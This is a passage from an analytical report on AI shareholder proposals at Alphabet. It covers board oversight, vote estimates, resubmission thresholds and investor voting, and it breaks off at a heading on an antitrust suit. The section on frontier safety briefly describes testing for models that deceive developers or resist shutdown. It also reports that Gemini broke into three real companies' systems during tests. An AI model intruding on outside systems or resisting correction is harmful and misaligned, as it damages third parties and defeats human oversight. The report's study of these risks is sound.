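SHARE accepted that the board had meant to strengthen oversight and that flexibility has some value, but objected that splitting responsibility for AI between the full board and three committees, without written terms, "diffuses accountability". If a serious problem went unnoticed, each group could reasonably have thought that another was watching for it. Responsibility is clearer within management, where Kent Walker, the chief legal officer, oversees the teams in charge of responsible AI development.

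SHARE also noted that Alphabet had explained the new arrangement only when it had to answer the proposal. An explanation in an opposing statement isn't binding, so the board could describe a different arrangement next year without amending anything. SHARE wanted assurance that directors monitor AI risks systematically and that there is a defined process for bringing serious ones to the board. It also asked whether the board knew beforehand that Google would drop pledges from its AI Principles. That question is a good test of whether oversight works, and Alphabet does not appear to have answered it publicly.

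The letter makes a weaker case that better oversight might prevent damage. It cites a $68 million settlement over claims that Google Assistant recorded private conversations, and settlements with families who alleged that Character.AI's chatbots had harmed children. Google was also a defendant in the Character.AI cases because of its ties to the start-up. The settlements show that AI can be expensive for Alphabet, but SHARE does not explain how a line in a charter would have changed the outcome.

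Alphabet's annual report provides better support. In it, the company warns investors that its AI tools may "negatively affect human rights", so it already treats this as a business risk. The Risk and Compliance Committee has to review the report's risk disclosures, and its members presumably read the warning every year, which amounts to limited oversight.

The Risk and Compliance Committee met once in 2025. That was about the normal pace, because the committee had existed for ten weeks by the end of the year and its charter requires at least four meetings annually. The 2027 proxy statement should give the first count for a full year, but that count will not show how often the committee discussed AI, and Alphabet does not publish the committee's minutes.

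### What other companies do

Some of Alphabet's rivals have assigned AI oversight to standing board committees in writing. SHARE reports that Microsoft's Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee has formal oversight of responsible AI, and that Meta's Privacy and Product Compliance Committee has formal oversight of generative AI. The consulting company Accenture lists AI among the risks that its audit committee discusses.

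These examples undermine the board's claim that naming AI would make a committee less flexible, since companies with equally fast-moving products have done so. They do not particularly support SHARE's choice of committee, because neither Microsoft nor Meta assigned AI oversight to its audit committee.

A charter also does not guarantee good results. Meta's committee had its current charter by May 2024. In August 2025 Reuters reported that an internal Meta document had allowed the company's chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. The directors either did not know about these rules or did not stop them. At most, the charter made clear which directors should answer for the failure.

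Practice among large companies is moving in SHARE's direction. Its letter cites a 2026 Glass Lewis study, which found that 63 per cent of the S&P 100, an index of very large US companies, had assigned AI oversight to a specific committee, most often the audit or technology committee. Almost half of the US investors surveyed thought that a charter or similar document should set out the board's role.

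The US National Institute of Standards and Technology suggests in its voluntary guidance on AI risk that organisations establish board committees to oversee that risk. Henderson and Smith (2026), in *Seven Questions Boards Should Ask After the 2026 Proxy Season*, advise boards to consider whether their structures and disclosures meet growing expectations about AI. Both work for EY, Alphabet's auditor.

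Alphabet is ahead of many companies in having a separate risk committee, which is still uncommon, according to Kohler's *Alphabet Is Rethinking Board Risk Oversight*. She advises boards that create one to choose its members strategically. Alphabet chose the three directors who already sat on its audit committee, which makes coordination easy but adds no new people to the work.

### Why so few investors agreed

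SHARE's proposal received about 461 million votes in favour and 11.86 billion against. Even without the Class B votes, its support was only an estimated 11.5 per cent. Many investors who wanted Alphabet to report on its training data evidently did not want it to change its board's duties.

Glass Lewis offers two explanations. Investors are reluctant to override a board on how it organises itself "unless the proponent has identified a clear problem" and a sensible solution. They may worry, too, that audit committees are overstretched, because boards keep giving them new risks to oversee on top of their main job of checking the accounts. Glass Lewis links that burden to a possible rise in accounting problems.

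The reluctance is plausible because SHARE could point to a gap in the charters, but not to a bad board decision about AI that resulted from it. Many investors may also have wanted to give a committee less than a year old time to prove itself. Investors showed little sign of wider discontent with the people involved. Ferguson, who chairs both committees, won an estimated 95.4 per cent of the vote excluding Class B shares.

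The concern about workload applies less clearly to Alphabet, because the board had just taken duties away from the Audit Committee. But the three directors are no less busy. They now serve on two committees instead of one, and Washington also chairs the Compensation Committee while holding a senior executive job at Salesforce. Giving AI to the Risk and Compliance Committee would not have solved their workload problem without new members.

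Neither explanation accounts for the fall in support from 7.4 to 3.7 per cent. Trillium's earlier proposal asked for more than SHARE's did in 2026, and the case for a written duty was weaker then, because the charter still mentioned human rights and the board could cite a committee that received regular reports on AI.

Under the current thresholds, Alphabet could keep the subject off its ballot until 2030. But the board can add AI to a committee's charter at any time without a shareholder vote, and each committee must review its charter at least once a year.

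## Do the proposals reach the safety of Alphabet's most capable models?

No proposal has directly addressed the safety of Alphabet's most capable models. Between 2023 and 2026, Alphabet's shareholders voted on sixteen proposals about AI, its uses and its oversight. None of the filers asked how Google tests its models for dangerous capabilities, how it decides whether a model is safe to release, or what it would do if people lost control of one. Nor did any filer mention the Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind's policy for handling risks from the most capable models, often called frontier risks.

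Google DeepMind published the framework in May 2024 and revised it in February and September 2025. It defines critical capability levels, the points at which a model without safeguards could help cause severe harm. A model might reach one if it could give real help to someone building a biological weapon or make serious cyberattacks much easier. The September 2025 version added harmful manipulation and also covers models that might resist correction or shutdown. Google DeepMind tests its models for early signs that they are approaching a level. If a model reaches one, the company is supposed to tighten security against theft and, before release, prepare a safety case, a reasoned argument that it has reduced the risk to an acceptable level. Google judges the results itself and can rewrite the framework.

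A shareholder could ask about all this without telling engineers how to do their work. The shareholder might request an annual report that states whether Google completed the tests before each major release and explains any exceptions. The shareholder might also ask whether anyone tells the directors when a model nears a critical level.

Google DeepMind published the framework after Alphabet had issued its 2024 proxy statement, so seven of the sixteen proposals came too early to mention it. The other nine went to a vote in 2025 and 2026, and their filers could have read the framework.

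### The nearest approaches

SHARE's 2026 proposal came closest to addressing the safety of Alphabet's most capable models, because it would have brought the framework, along with other AI policies, before the Audit Committee. But the committee could have left the framework out of its discussions with the full board. SHARE also argued mainly from human rights, so probably few investors thought they were voting on biological weapons.

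The wording of Trillium's 2024 proposal also covered model safety, because one of the AI Principles that Trillium wanted a committee to enforce was that AI should "be built and tested for safety". But Trillium's examples concerned consumer products and children's privacy.

Two filers used the word "existential", in opposite senses. Arjuna accused Alphabet in 2024 of developing generative AI without addressing "the existential threats posed by the technology", but its resolution asked only about misinformation and disinformation. Its letter to shareholders that May, to which the 500-word limit did not apply, described the request the same way (Arjuna Capital, 2024). Vancity warned in 2026 that the falsehoods generative AI produces were an "existential threat" to the technology itself.

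Vancity touched on a release decision when it pointed out that Google had removed its Gemma model from AI Studio, a platform for developers, in October 2025, after a US senator complained that the model had invented criminal allegations about her. Vancity used the episode as evidence about false information and didn't ask who at Google decides that a model is ready for release.

### Why investors have not asked

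The exclusion rules explain part of the gap. A proposal barring Google from releasing a model until it passed a particular test would probably count as micromanagement. Alphabet also tells shareholders it is less inclined to support proposals that are "narrowly focused" or try to micromanage the company.

A request for a report is much safer from exclusion. An investor could copy NLPC's proposal on training data almost word for word, changing the subject to dangerous capabilities. In January 2024 the SEC's staff refused to let Apple exclude a proposal from the AFL-CIO, the US union federation, requesting a report on Apple's use of AI. Alphabet rarely tries to exclude proposals, so it can't have kept many off the ballot. But filers sometimes withdraw proposals after private talks, and one on frontier risk could have been withdrawn before a vote.

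The filers' backgrounds probably matter more. Most of them came to AI from human rights, media or political campaigns, and they ask the same questions about it that they asked about social media and cloud computing. Even a proposal labeled "AI safety" can be about something else. In 2023, GeekWire, a technology news site, used that label for a Microsoft proposal about misinformation, backed by former Nirvana bassist Krist Novoselic and other shareholders. Microsoft's board responded by describing the company's work against misinformation.

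Organisations that specialise in catastrophic AI risk have mostly worked on research and legislation. Cost can't be the main obstacle to filing a proposal, since a small shareholding is enough. But a group without shares would need a shareholder to file for it, and Alphabet's board already complains about proposals submitted for "special interest groups that are not shareholders".

Filers also need to persuade investors that a risk could cost them money. This is fairly easy for privacy or defamation, where they can cite fines and settlements, but harder for a catastrophe that has not happened. They can argue that investors who own shares in many companies may lose money across their whole portfolios from harm that Alphabet's AI does to others, and Trillium made a version of this argument in 2024. A disaster large enough to damage the economy would be the clearest case, but Trillium did not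 mention one.

SOC Investment Group is a good test of this explanation, because it knows about extreme risk but has chosen another subject for its proposals. It writes on its campaign page, *Artificial Intelligence*, that even the leading laboratories acknowledge "significant, and perhaps existential, risks to society". Yet its proposals at Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle, apparently for their 2027 meetings, ask how much revenue each company earns from AI and how much it needs for a competitive return on its investment. SOC presumably expects more investors to vote for these proposals than for ones about extreme risk. The answers might lead shareholders to demand less spending, but they might equally lead them to demand faster sales, which would not improve safety.

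### Other companies, and 2027

Other companies' AI proposals show the same gap. According to Glass Lewis, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta have received the overwhelming majority of AI proposals put to a vote. Its review of those proposals from 2024 to 2026 describes none on catastrophic risk. The subjects include deepfakes, discrimination, and data centres' use of energy and water. A 2026 proposal for a worker-oriented AI advisory council at Amazon won 0.001 per cent of the vote. Shareholders asked Berkshire Hathaway in 2025 for a board committee on AI and asked Walmart in 2026 about the effects of automation on its workforce, but neither company develops frontier models.

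Microsoft's ballots have been similar. Open MIC reports that the 2023 misinformation proposal won over 21 per cent of the vote there. In 2025 Microsoft's shareholders voted on a proposal about censorship in generative AI, but human rights proposals drew the most support. One, on data centres in Saudi Arabia and countries with similar human rights records, received more than 27 per cent, according to GeekWire. A proposal for 2026 from IPJC, a Catholic social justice centre in Seattle, again focuses on human rights and on customers who misuse Microsoft's AI and cloud services (IPJC, 2026).

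Microsoft would be a better place than Alphabet to try a proposal on catastrophic risk. It has no controlling founder, so the vote would show more clearly what investors think. The proposal would also be more likely to reach the ballot. Holloway (2026) reports in *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027* that the company has agreed to preserve shareholders' right to submit proposals through 2027, even if the SEC abolishes its rule on shareholder proposals. The agreement settled a proposal from NLPC, which has made the same request at Procter & Gamble and Oracle, according to Mr. CorpGov (2026) in *Shareholder Proposals Concerning... Shareholder Proposals*.

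Alphabet is not publicly known to have made any such promise. If the rule is removed, an investor could still present a proposal at the meeting under the company's bylaws, but a proposal presented this way in 2023 received very few votes. It concerned the vesting of performance stock units and was not in the proxy statement. Alphabet counted 8,959 votes in favour and 12.8 billion against.

At the start of December 2026, no frontier-risk proposal for Alphabet's 2027 meeting was public. One could still appear, because the filing deadline had not passed and many proposals become public only with the proxy statement in April. It would have to differ from SHARE's proposal, which Alphabet can now exclude.

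### The board's evidence on model safety

Although nobody asked about frontier risk, the board brought up model safety in its 2026 reply to Vancity. Alphabet wrote that Gemini 3 had undergone "the most comprehensive safety evaluations of any Google AI model to date" and cited its model cards, its February 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report, and partnerships with the outside evaluators Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode.

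The claim about Gemini 3 compares Google only with its own past, and it covers the amount of testing but not the results. Testing by outsiders is better evidence, but the board did not explain what they tested, how much access they had or what they found. Apollo Research is best known for testing whether models deceive their developers or secretly pursue their own goals. This frontier risk has little to do with whether an AI Overview gets a fact wrong, so the board was partly answering a different question from the one Vancity had asked.

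The board added that the internal committees overseeing this work "include members of Google's senior management and our Board". Pichai is both a senior manager and a director, so his membership alone would make this true. The statement therefore doesn't show that independent directors take part in the reviews.

Alphabet also states at the front of the proxy statement that it does not incorporate any websites or materials it refers to. The reports that the board cites, including any commitments in model cards or progress reports, are therefore not part of the filing on which shareholders vote.

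In its replies to AI proposals in 2025 and 2026, the board never named the Frontier Safety Framework. It did cite the similarly named Secure AI Framework, a separate policy on protecting AI systems from attackers. The omission is odd because the Frontier Safety Framework has led to some of Google's most informative disclosures. When Google launched Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it published a report on the model's results under the framework and concluded that the model had not reached any critical level. Citing that report would have strengthened the board's reply to SHARE. Perhaps the board saw no need to raise a policy that no filer had mentioned.

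The board once cited a promise about frontier testing, in its 2024 reply to the proposal on targeted advertising. Alphabet referred there to its agreement to comply with the White House AI commitments, which Google and other developers had made in July 2023. These included testing models for biological and cyber risks before release and publishing reports on major new models. A year later Alphabet reused much of the reply but left out the commitments, possibly because a new administration had taken office.

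### Late disclosure

That same spring, Google was late with a safety report on its newest model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The delay overlapped with the publication of the proxy statement:

- On 25 March 2025 Google released the model, which it called experimental, without a model card.
- On 16 April it published a short card that did not mention the framework.
- On 25 April Alphabet issued its proxy statement, which cited the card for an older model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, as an example of its openness.
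- On 28 April Google published a fuller card with results from its tests for dangerous capabilities.

Alphabet wrote in its proxy statement that it had pioneered model cards and "continuously refined" them. Google researchers did propose the idea in 2018, but the statement did not mention that people had been using Google's newest model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, for three weeks before it had a card. The missing information was important because the fuller card showed that the model had passed an early-warning threshold for cyberattacks, though it had not reached the critical level.

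Google defended the release as experimental and said it had tested the model beforehand. That defence would be more convincing if Google had limited access to a small group, but it offered the model free to the public within days. In August 2025 *Time* reported that 60 British parliamentarians had accused Google of breaking safety commitments it made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Google replied that it was honouring the commitments and that outside testers, including Apollo Research, had examined the model. It also told the magazine that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had received the model only after release. Google did better with Gemini 3, which it gave to the institute early.

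A more serious case became public in September 2026, three months after the annual meeting and too late to influence the vote. *The Indian Express* reported that Gemini had hacked three companies, in what it called the first known breakout by Google's AI. Google confirmed that its model had entered real companies' systems during tests. The case involved the same kind of ability that had triggered the early warning in 2025.

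Unlike earlier filers, future filers can cite the break-ins as a documented failure involving one of Alphabet's own advanced models. They could use a proposal to ask when the directors learned of the break-ins and how soon Google told the affected companies.

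## How did the other shareholders vote, and why has support fallen?

Four AI proposals at Alphabet, two in 2023 and two in 2024, probably won a majority of outside shareholders' votes. None has done so since. These are estimates, because Alphabet publishes only the total votes on each proposal, not a breakdown by share class.

### Estimating the outside vote

Any estimate needs an assumption about Class B. The usual one is that every Class B share voted, and voted as the board recommended. Take the 2026 proposal on training data, which drew about 1,511 million votes for and 10,807 million against. By Alphabet's share count, Class B carried 8,358 million votes that year, and Page and Brin held 7,480 million of them. In millions of votes, there are three ways to work out support:

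- Remove all Class B votes: 1,511 / (1,511 + 10,807 − 8,358) = 38.2%.
- Remove only the founders' votes: 1,511 / (1,511 + 10,807 − 7,480) = 31.2%.
- Count each Class B share once, which gives Class B 836 million votes: 1,511 / (1,511 + 10,807 − 8,358 + 836) = 31.5%.

Removing all Class B votes best reflects what outside shareholders think. Counting each share once shows whether the proposal would have passed if Class A and Class B shares had equal votes. Removing only the founders' votes is less useful, because it leaves other insiders, such as the director John Doerr, with ten votes a share. The last two methods give similar results only because they happen to leave Class B with a similar number of votes. Class B holders other than the founders had 878 million votes, and all of Class B would have 836 million at one vote a share.

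The choice of method matters more for a popular proposal. In 2026 the proposal for equal voting had the support of about 96 per cent of votes if Class B shares are excluded, 79 per cent if the founders' votes are excluded, and 80 per cent if every share counts as one vote.

Most of the disagreement between published figures comes from which votes they count as independent. Open MIC's *2024 Shareholder Votes Send Strong Message to Meta and Alphabet* (2024) puts support that year at 81 per cent of the independent vote for equal voting and 45.7 per cent for the misinformation proposal. Open MIC left out the founders and "a small group of corporate insiders". Removing the votes of all the directors and executive officers in Alphabet's 2024 ownership table reproduces both numbers. But this still counts about 920 million Class B votes as independent, more than half of them held by Eric Schmidt,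 Google's former chief executive. Without any Class B votes, support for the misinformation proposal rises to 56 per cent, a majority of outside shareholders' votes.

SHARE's estimate that 48.1 per cent of Class A votes backed its 2024 advertising proposal has the same problem, as it matches the level of support after excluding only the votes of directors and officers. The actual share was probably higher, at about 59 per cent.

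NorthStar's figure of 98 per cent for equal voting in 2025 excludes all Class B votes, according to a footnote in PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*. Using the number of Class B shares that Alphabet gave for the record date, the figure is 97 per cent. NorthStar also drew on the annual report, which came out two months earlier and probably gave a slightly higher number of Class B shares, since holders gradually convert them. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* counts abstentions, so its estimates, such as 37.6 per cent for the training-data proposal, are a little lower than the ones here.

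The assumption that all Class B votes were cast against the proposals may not be quite right. Applied to the 2024 vote on equal voting, it leaves only 6 million outside votes against, or 99.8 per cent support, which is hard to believe with nearly four billion votes. More likely, some Class B holders did not vote, or voted for equal voting. Subtracting all Class B votes from the opposition would then overstate outside shareholders' support.

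### Which proposals had a majority?

The table shows the results of two of the methods for all sixteen AI proposals, using each year's share counts. The 2023 counts come from Alphabet's *2023 Proxy Statement* (2023). "Without Class B" estimates the outside vote, and "one vote each" gives every Class A and Class B share one vote.

| Year | Lead filer | Subject | Support | Without Class B | One vote each |
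|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2023 | SHARE | Targeted advertising | 18.0% | 59% | 48% |
| 2023 | Trillium | Algorithm disclosure | 17.0% | 55% | 45% |
| 2023 | SumOfUs | Data centre locations | 13.1% | 43% | 35% |
| 2023 | Human rights investors | Review of the audit committee | 8.4% | 27% | 22% |
| 2024 | SHARE | Targeted advertising | 18.6% | 59% | 49% |
| 2024 | Arjuna Capital | Misinformation | 17.6% | 56% | 46% |
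| 2024 | Trillium | Board oversight of AI | 7.4% | 24% | 19% |
| 2025 | SHARE | Targeted advertising | 14.3% | 45% | 37% |
| 2025 | NLPC | Training data | 12.4% | 40% | 32% |
| 2025 | Zevin | Conflict-affected areas | 4.5% | 14% | 12% |
| 2025 | Inspire | Bias in generative AI | 0.5% | 1% | 1% |
| 2026 | NLPC | Training data | 12.3% | 38% | 32% |
| 2026 | Vancity | Misinformation | 9.3% | 29% | 24% |
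| 2026 | Zevin | Customer data and government use | 6.0% | 19% | 15% |
| 2026 | SHARE | Board oversight of AI | 3.7% | 12% | 10% |
| 2026 | Inspire | Water use | 1.5% | 5% | 4% |

The table leaves out a 2025 proposal about preloading AI apps on Android phones. An investor presented it at the meeting although it was not in the proxy statement, and Alphabet counted 342 votes in favour.

Four proposals have majority support when Class B votes are excluded: the 2023 and 2024 advertising proposals, the algorithm proposal and Arjuna's misinformation proposal. When only the founders' votes are excluded, support for each is between 42 and 46 per cent.

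Both 2024 majorities among outside shareholders look solid, as does the one for the 2023 advertising proposal. All three would have held even if no Class B holders other than Page, Brin, Doerr and Schmidt had voted. These smaller holders had about 417 million votes in 2023 and 380 million in 2024. The fourth majority, for the 2023 algorithm proposal, is doubtful because its margin was about 386 million votes. If none of the smaller holders had voted, outside support for it would have been just under half.

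None of the sixteen proposals would have passed if Class A and Class B shares had carried one vote each. The 2024 advertising proposal would have come closest, with 2,342 million votes for and about 2,473 million against. It would have lost because Class B holders own a good deal of the company, and their shares would have counted against it. Giving Class C shares a vote as well would probably not have changed the result, because the founders must own at least as many Class C shares as Class B.

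Every AI proposal would have failed even without the founders' extra votes, but in 2024 those votes turned a narrow loss into a lopsided one. The board would have found 49 per cent support very hard to dismiss, while the actual 18.6 per cent looks like a minority complaint.

### Which proposals can return in 2027?

The lopsided results also have a legal effect, because the founders' votes count under the resubmission thresholds. For the 2027 meeting, votes since 2022 determine the threshold, which applies only if the latest vote was in 2024 or later.

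| Subject | Votes since 2022 | Latest support | Threshold | Can Alphabet exclude it? |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Targeted advertising | 3 | 14.3% | 25% | Yes |
| Training data | 2 | 12.3% | 15% | Yes |
| Board oversight of AI | 2 | 3.7% | 15% | Yes |
| Conflict-affected areas | 1 | 4.5% | 5% | Yes |
| Bias in generative AI | 1 | 0.5% | 5% | Yes |
| Water use | 1 | 1.5% | 5% | Yes |
| Misinformation | 1 or 2 | 9.3% | 5% or 15% | Only if the 2024 and 2026 requests count as one subject |
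| Customer data and government use | 1 or 2 | 6.0% | 5% or 15% | Only if it counts as the same subject as conflict-affected areas |

The other three proposals from 2023, on algorithms, data centre locations and the audit committee, face no threshold because shareholders last voted on them too long ago. Alphabet could still argue that a new version covers the same subject as a later proposal. For example, a request to review the audit committee's oversight of AI would closely resemble SHARE's proposal.

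With Class B voting against, a proposal needs far more outside support than the thresholds suggest. Only about a third of the votes cast on a typical proposal in 2026 came from outside Class B, so the thresholds worked out as follows:

- 5 per cent of all votes took about 16 per cent of outside votes.
- 15 per cent took about 47 per cent.
- 25 per cent took about 78 per cent.

From its third vote onwards, a proposal at Alphabet needs more than three quarters of outside votes to be sure it can be resubmitted. Proposals for equal voting easily win that share, but no AI proposal has come close to it.

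The advertising proposal shows the effect best. In 2025 it won about 45 per cent of outside votes, well over the 25 per cent it needed, but the founders' votes reduced its official support to 14.3 per cent. The same happened to the proposals on training data and conflict-affected areas, which would both have cleared their thresholds on outside votes alone. The misinformation and customer-data proposals would also have cleared theirs, even if each counted as a second vote.

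Class B votes made the difference for three of the six subjects that Alphabet can clearly exclude in 2027. The other three would have fallen short even without the founders' votes. SHARE's oversight proposal won about 12 per cent of outside votes when it needed 15, and Inspire's two proposals would have missed even the 5 per cent threshold.

Alphabet may still include some of these proposals in its proxy statement, but an investor planning a campaign of several years has to allow for the possibility that Alphabet will exclude its proposal. A company without a controlling shareholder would have had to keep including the advertising proposal.

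### How the largest investors voted

A few asset managers hold a large part of the outside vote. According to Alphabet, BlackRock last reported about 357 million Class A shares, of which it could vote 321 million, and Vanguard reported 494 million. Together the two firms had roughly a fifth of the outside votes cast in 2026. If both oppose a proposal, it needs about 63 per cent of the remaining outside votes to win an outside majority.

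BlackRock and Vanguard have nearly stopped supporting proposals on social and environmental subjects. By BlackRock's count, it backed 47 per cent of them in the year to June 2021, about 4 per cent in the year to June 2024 and under 2 per cent the following year. Vanguard reported that its funds supported none of the roughly 400 it considered in the 2024 US proxy season. Both firms have mostly explained this by saying that many proposals are too prescriptive or ask for things that companies already do.

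The support for SHARE's 2024 advertising proposal is more impressive given Vanguard's voting record. If Vanguard's funds voted all their shares against it, about 68 per cent of the remaining outside votes were in favour.

State Street, the third of the big index managers, has generally supported more of these proposals than the other two, though its support has fallen as well. Since a reorganisation in January 2026, Vanguard's subsidiaries have reported their holdings separately. This could eventually lead to split votes, but the subsidiaries would all have to become much more willing to support social proposals before it made a difference to these ones.

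Norway's sovereign wealth fund is more selective. Its manager, NBIM, published its voting intentions for all the 2026 proposals, with reasons. It backed Vancity's proposal on misinformation and Zevin's on customer data, saying that Alphabet's disclosure did not meet its needs as an investor. It opposed the proposals on training data, board oversight and water because it saw no significant gaps in how Alphabet managed or reported those risks.

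The fund's judgement on training data is hard to follow. The board gave little evidence that its controls worked on either subject, and other outside investors ranked the two proposals in the opposite order. Politics may have played a part on both sides, but careful investors can also read the same disclosures and disagree about what is missing.

NBIM also supported equal voting, but it voted to re-elect all ten directors, including the members of the governance committee that defends the share structure.

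### What the proxy advisers recommended

Many smaller institutions rely on proxy advisers, and votes at Alphabet have followed their advice fairly closely. In 2025 Glass Lewis recommended voting for the proposals on targeted advertising and training data, which won about 45 and 40 per cent of outside votes. It recommended voting against those on conflict-affected areas and bias in generative AI, which won 14 and 1 per cent.

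That doesn't prove the advice changed how shareholders voted, because Glass Lewis and its clients may have liked the same proposals. Glass Lewis wrote that more disclosure would help shareholders understand how Alphabet manages AI-related risks, a conclusion many investors would have reached on their own. It also marked the proposal on conflict-affected areas as one for clients to examine themselves.

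The 2025 vote on Larry Page's re-election is better evidence that outside shareholders will act together. Page had attended every regular board meeting in 2024 but missed two special ones, which put him below the usual minimum of 75 per cent attendance. Glass Lewis advised voting against him for that reason, and ISS has a similar attendance policy. Votes against Page rose from 248 million in 2024 to 2,385 million in 2025, then fell to about 254 million in 2026. Excluding Class B shares, roughly 60 per cent of the 2025 vote went against him.

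Outside shareholders cast more votes against a founder who had missed two meetings than against the board's position on any AI proposal that year. Attendance is easy to check, and many institutions apply a written attendance rule at every company. No such rule exists for AI, so investors have to decide whether Alphabet's existing reports are good enough. When in doubt, most large managers side with the board.

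ISS has become less inclined to support some of these proposals. For meetings from February 2026, it dropped its general preference for several kinds of human rights and climate disclosure, and now judges each proposal case by case. This may have hurt the proposals from Zevin and SHARE in particular, but Zevin's result improved in 2026, so the change cannot have mattered much to that vote.

### Why average support fell

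Average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4 per cent in 2024 to 9.8 per cent in 2025 and 7.6 per cent in 2026, according to Glass Lewis. Much of the fall comes from a change in what shareholders were voting on, rather than from their losing interest.

The clearest case is the fall between 2025 and 2026, when Glass Lewis's figures allow three comparisons of the same request at the same company:

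- NLPC's training-data proposal went from 12.4 to 12.3 per cent at Alphabet.
- The same proposal rose from 9.9 to 10.2 per cent at Meta.
- A proposal at Amazon on whether AI and data centres would derail its climate targets fell from 20.1 to 18.4 per cent.

Average support for these three fell by half a percentage point, while the overall average fell by more than two. New and weaker proposals accounted for most of the difference. There were at least ten AI proposals in 2026, so the near-total defeat of the proposal at Amazon for a worker-oriented AI council could alone have lowered the average by as much as 0.8 points.

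A change in the mix of proposals only partly explains the earlier fall. At Alphabet, average support for the AI proposals in the table fell from 14.5 per cent in 2024 to 7.9 per cent in 2025. Inspire's proposal on bias, which received under half a per cent, accounts for about 2.5 points of that drop. Arjuna's misinformation proposal was also missing from the 2025 ballot. But SHARE's advertising proposal asked for the same assessment in both years, and its support fell from about 59 to 45 per cent of outside votes, which a different mix of proposals cannot explain.

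Support also fell outside AI. A proposal for a report on children's online safety was on the ballot in both years, and its support among outside shareholders fell from about 46 to 30 per cent. Support for equal voting hardly changed. Outside shareholders were evidently still willing to oppose Alphabet's board in 2025, but many had become less willing to support social proposals.

The averages across the three companies also depend on where proposals are filed. Amazon has no controlling founder, so a proposal there gets a much higher share of the vote than one that is equally popular with outside investors at Alphabet or Meta. If filers move from Amazon to the other two, the average falls even when nobody has changed their mind.

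### Political and regulatory pressure

Asset managers had good reason to be cautious by 2025. In November 2024, Texas and ten other Republican-led states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, alleging they had used their shareholdings to reduce coal production. The companies denied it. Although the case was about climate, it showed large managers that a vote or a private meeting could later be used as evidence in court.

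The SEC's staff added to the pressure in February 2025 with new guidance on ownership filings. An investor with more than 5 per cent of a class of voting shares can file a short ownership form if it does not seek to influence control of the company. Under the guidance, an investor could lose that right by pressing management to adopt a policy, for instance by tying its support for directors to that policy. BlackRock and Vanguard briefly suspended their meetings with companies while they worked out what this meant. The guidance applies to BlackRock at Alphabet because it holds about 6 per cent of the Class A shares.

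A manager can still vote for a shareholder proposal, but this makes it riskier to follow up the vote with the kind of pressure that gets results. A manager that wants to avoid trouble may also find it simpler to oppose social proposals in general than to defend each vote to a hostile attorney general.

Officials have also targeted the proxy advisers. Texas passed a law in 2025 requiring them to warn clients when their advice is based on anything other than financial interests, but a federal judge blocked the state from enforcing it against ISS and Glass Lewis. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the SEC and other agencies to review the advisers' role. By then Glass Lewis had announced that it would stop offering a single standard set of recommendations from 2027. In January 2026 JPMorgan's asset management arm, one of Alphabet's twenty largest shareholders, stopped using outside advisers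 for its US votes.

The timing only partly fits political pressure as an explanation. SHARE's advertising proposal lost support four months after the SEC's guidance, as one would expect if the guidance mattered. But BlackRock's support for social proposals had already fallen by nine tenths before 2025, while AI proposals at Alphabet were still winning majorities among outside shareholders. Support for NLPC's proposal then held steady through the campaign against the advisers. Its conservative filer may have protected it, since a manager could hardly be accused of left-wing activism for supporting it. Political pressure probably explains some of the fall in 2025 but little of the fall in 2026.

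### What happens where nobody has control?

Recent AI proposals at Microsoft and Amazon, where no founder has control, have not done much better than Alphabet's would have if all its shares had equal votes. This suggests that founder control is not the main reason such proposals fail.

The best comparison between Alphabet and Amazon comes from climate proposals in 2026. Trillium asked Alphabet how it would meet its climate goals despite the electricity its data centres use, and the proposal won 7.4 per cent of the vote. A similar proposal at Amazon won 18.4 per cent. If each Class A and Class B share at Alphabet had carried one vote, Trillium's proposal would have won about 19 per cent, nearly the same as at Amazon.

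NLPC's training-data proposal had a similar result. It won about 36 per cent at Microsoft in December 2024, where no founder's votes were needed to defeat it. Six months later it won 12.4 per cent at Alphabet, which becomes 32 per cent with one vote per share and 40 per cent among outside shareholders alone. Investors in the two companies seem to have viewed it similarly.

Meta can serve as a rough check, although Mark Zuckerberg controls it. Glass Lewis reports that the equal-voting proposal there won 26.5 per cent in 2026 and NLPC's proposal won 10.2 per cent. NLPC's proposal therefore received about 38 votes for every 100 that the equal-voting proposal received, compared with about 39 at Alphabet.

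The proposals of 2024 fit this pattern less well. That year a union-backed request for a report on AI won 37.5 per cent at Apple and about 43 per cent at Netflix. With equal votes, the two strongest proposals at Alphabet would have won somewhat more, 46 and 49 per cent. The gap was much wider for Arjuna's proposal on misinformation, which won about 21 per cent at Microsoft in December 2023, less than half of what it would have won at Alphabet six months later with equal votes. At Meta, by Open MIC's estimate, it won 56.3 per cent of the independent vote.

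Events may explain some of this. Gemini's failure with historical images came between the Microsoft and Alphabet votes, and Alphabet and Meta run large platforms on which false content spreads. But investors may also vote more freely where a founder is certain to win. A fund manager who supports a proposal at Microsoft has to consider that it might pass. At Alphabet, the manager can cast the same vote as a protest about AI or the share structure, knowing the proposal will fail. If that is common, the outside estimates overstate how many shareholders would support these proposals if their votes could decide the result.

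## What has changed Alphabet's conduct when votes could not?

A lawsuit by two public pension funds led to a change to Alphabet's board that no recent shareholder proposal has achieved. The funds sued the company's directors and officers in 2021 over Google's alleged antitrust violations. To settle, Alphabet agreed in May 2025 to create a board committee and spend at least $500 million on compliance.

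### Why a lawsuit can bind a controlled company

Page and Brin can choose Alphabet's directors, but they can't excuse those directors from their legal duties. Under Delaware law, directors and officers must be loyal to the company and may not knowingly make it break the law, even if that would be profitable. A company can sue directors who breach these duties. Since a board will rarely sue its own members, a shareholder may sue on the company's behalf in a derivative lawsuit. Any damages go to the company.

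Such a suit doesn't depend on votes. The shareholder must have owned stock at the time of the alleged wrong and must keep it throughout the case, but there is no minimum number of shares. A judge decides whether the case may proceed and whether any settlement is fair. A court can then enforce the settlement, whereas Alphabet's board could lawfully ignore a proposal that won every vote.

The pension funds sued Page and Brin as directors, officers and controlling shareholders, so a defeat could also have cost the founders their own money. But a shareholder who sues has to show that someone broke a legal duty. No court would order Alphabet to publish a report on AI merely because investors would find it useful.

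### The antitrust suit

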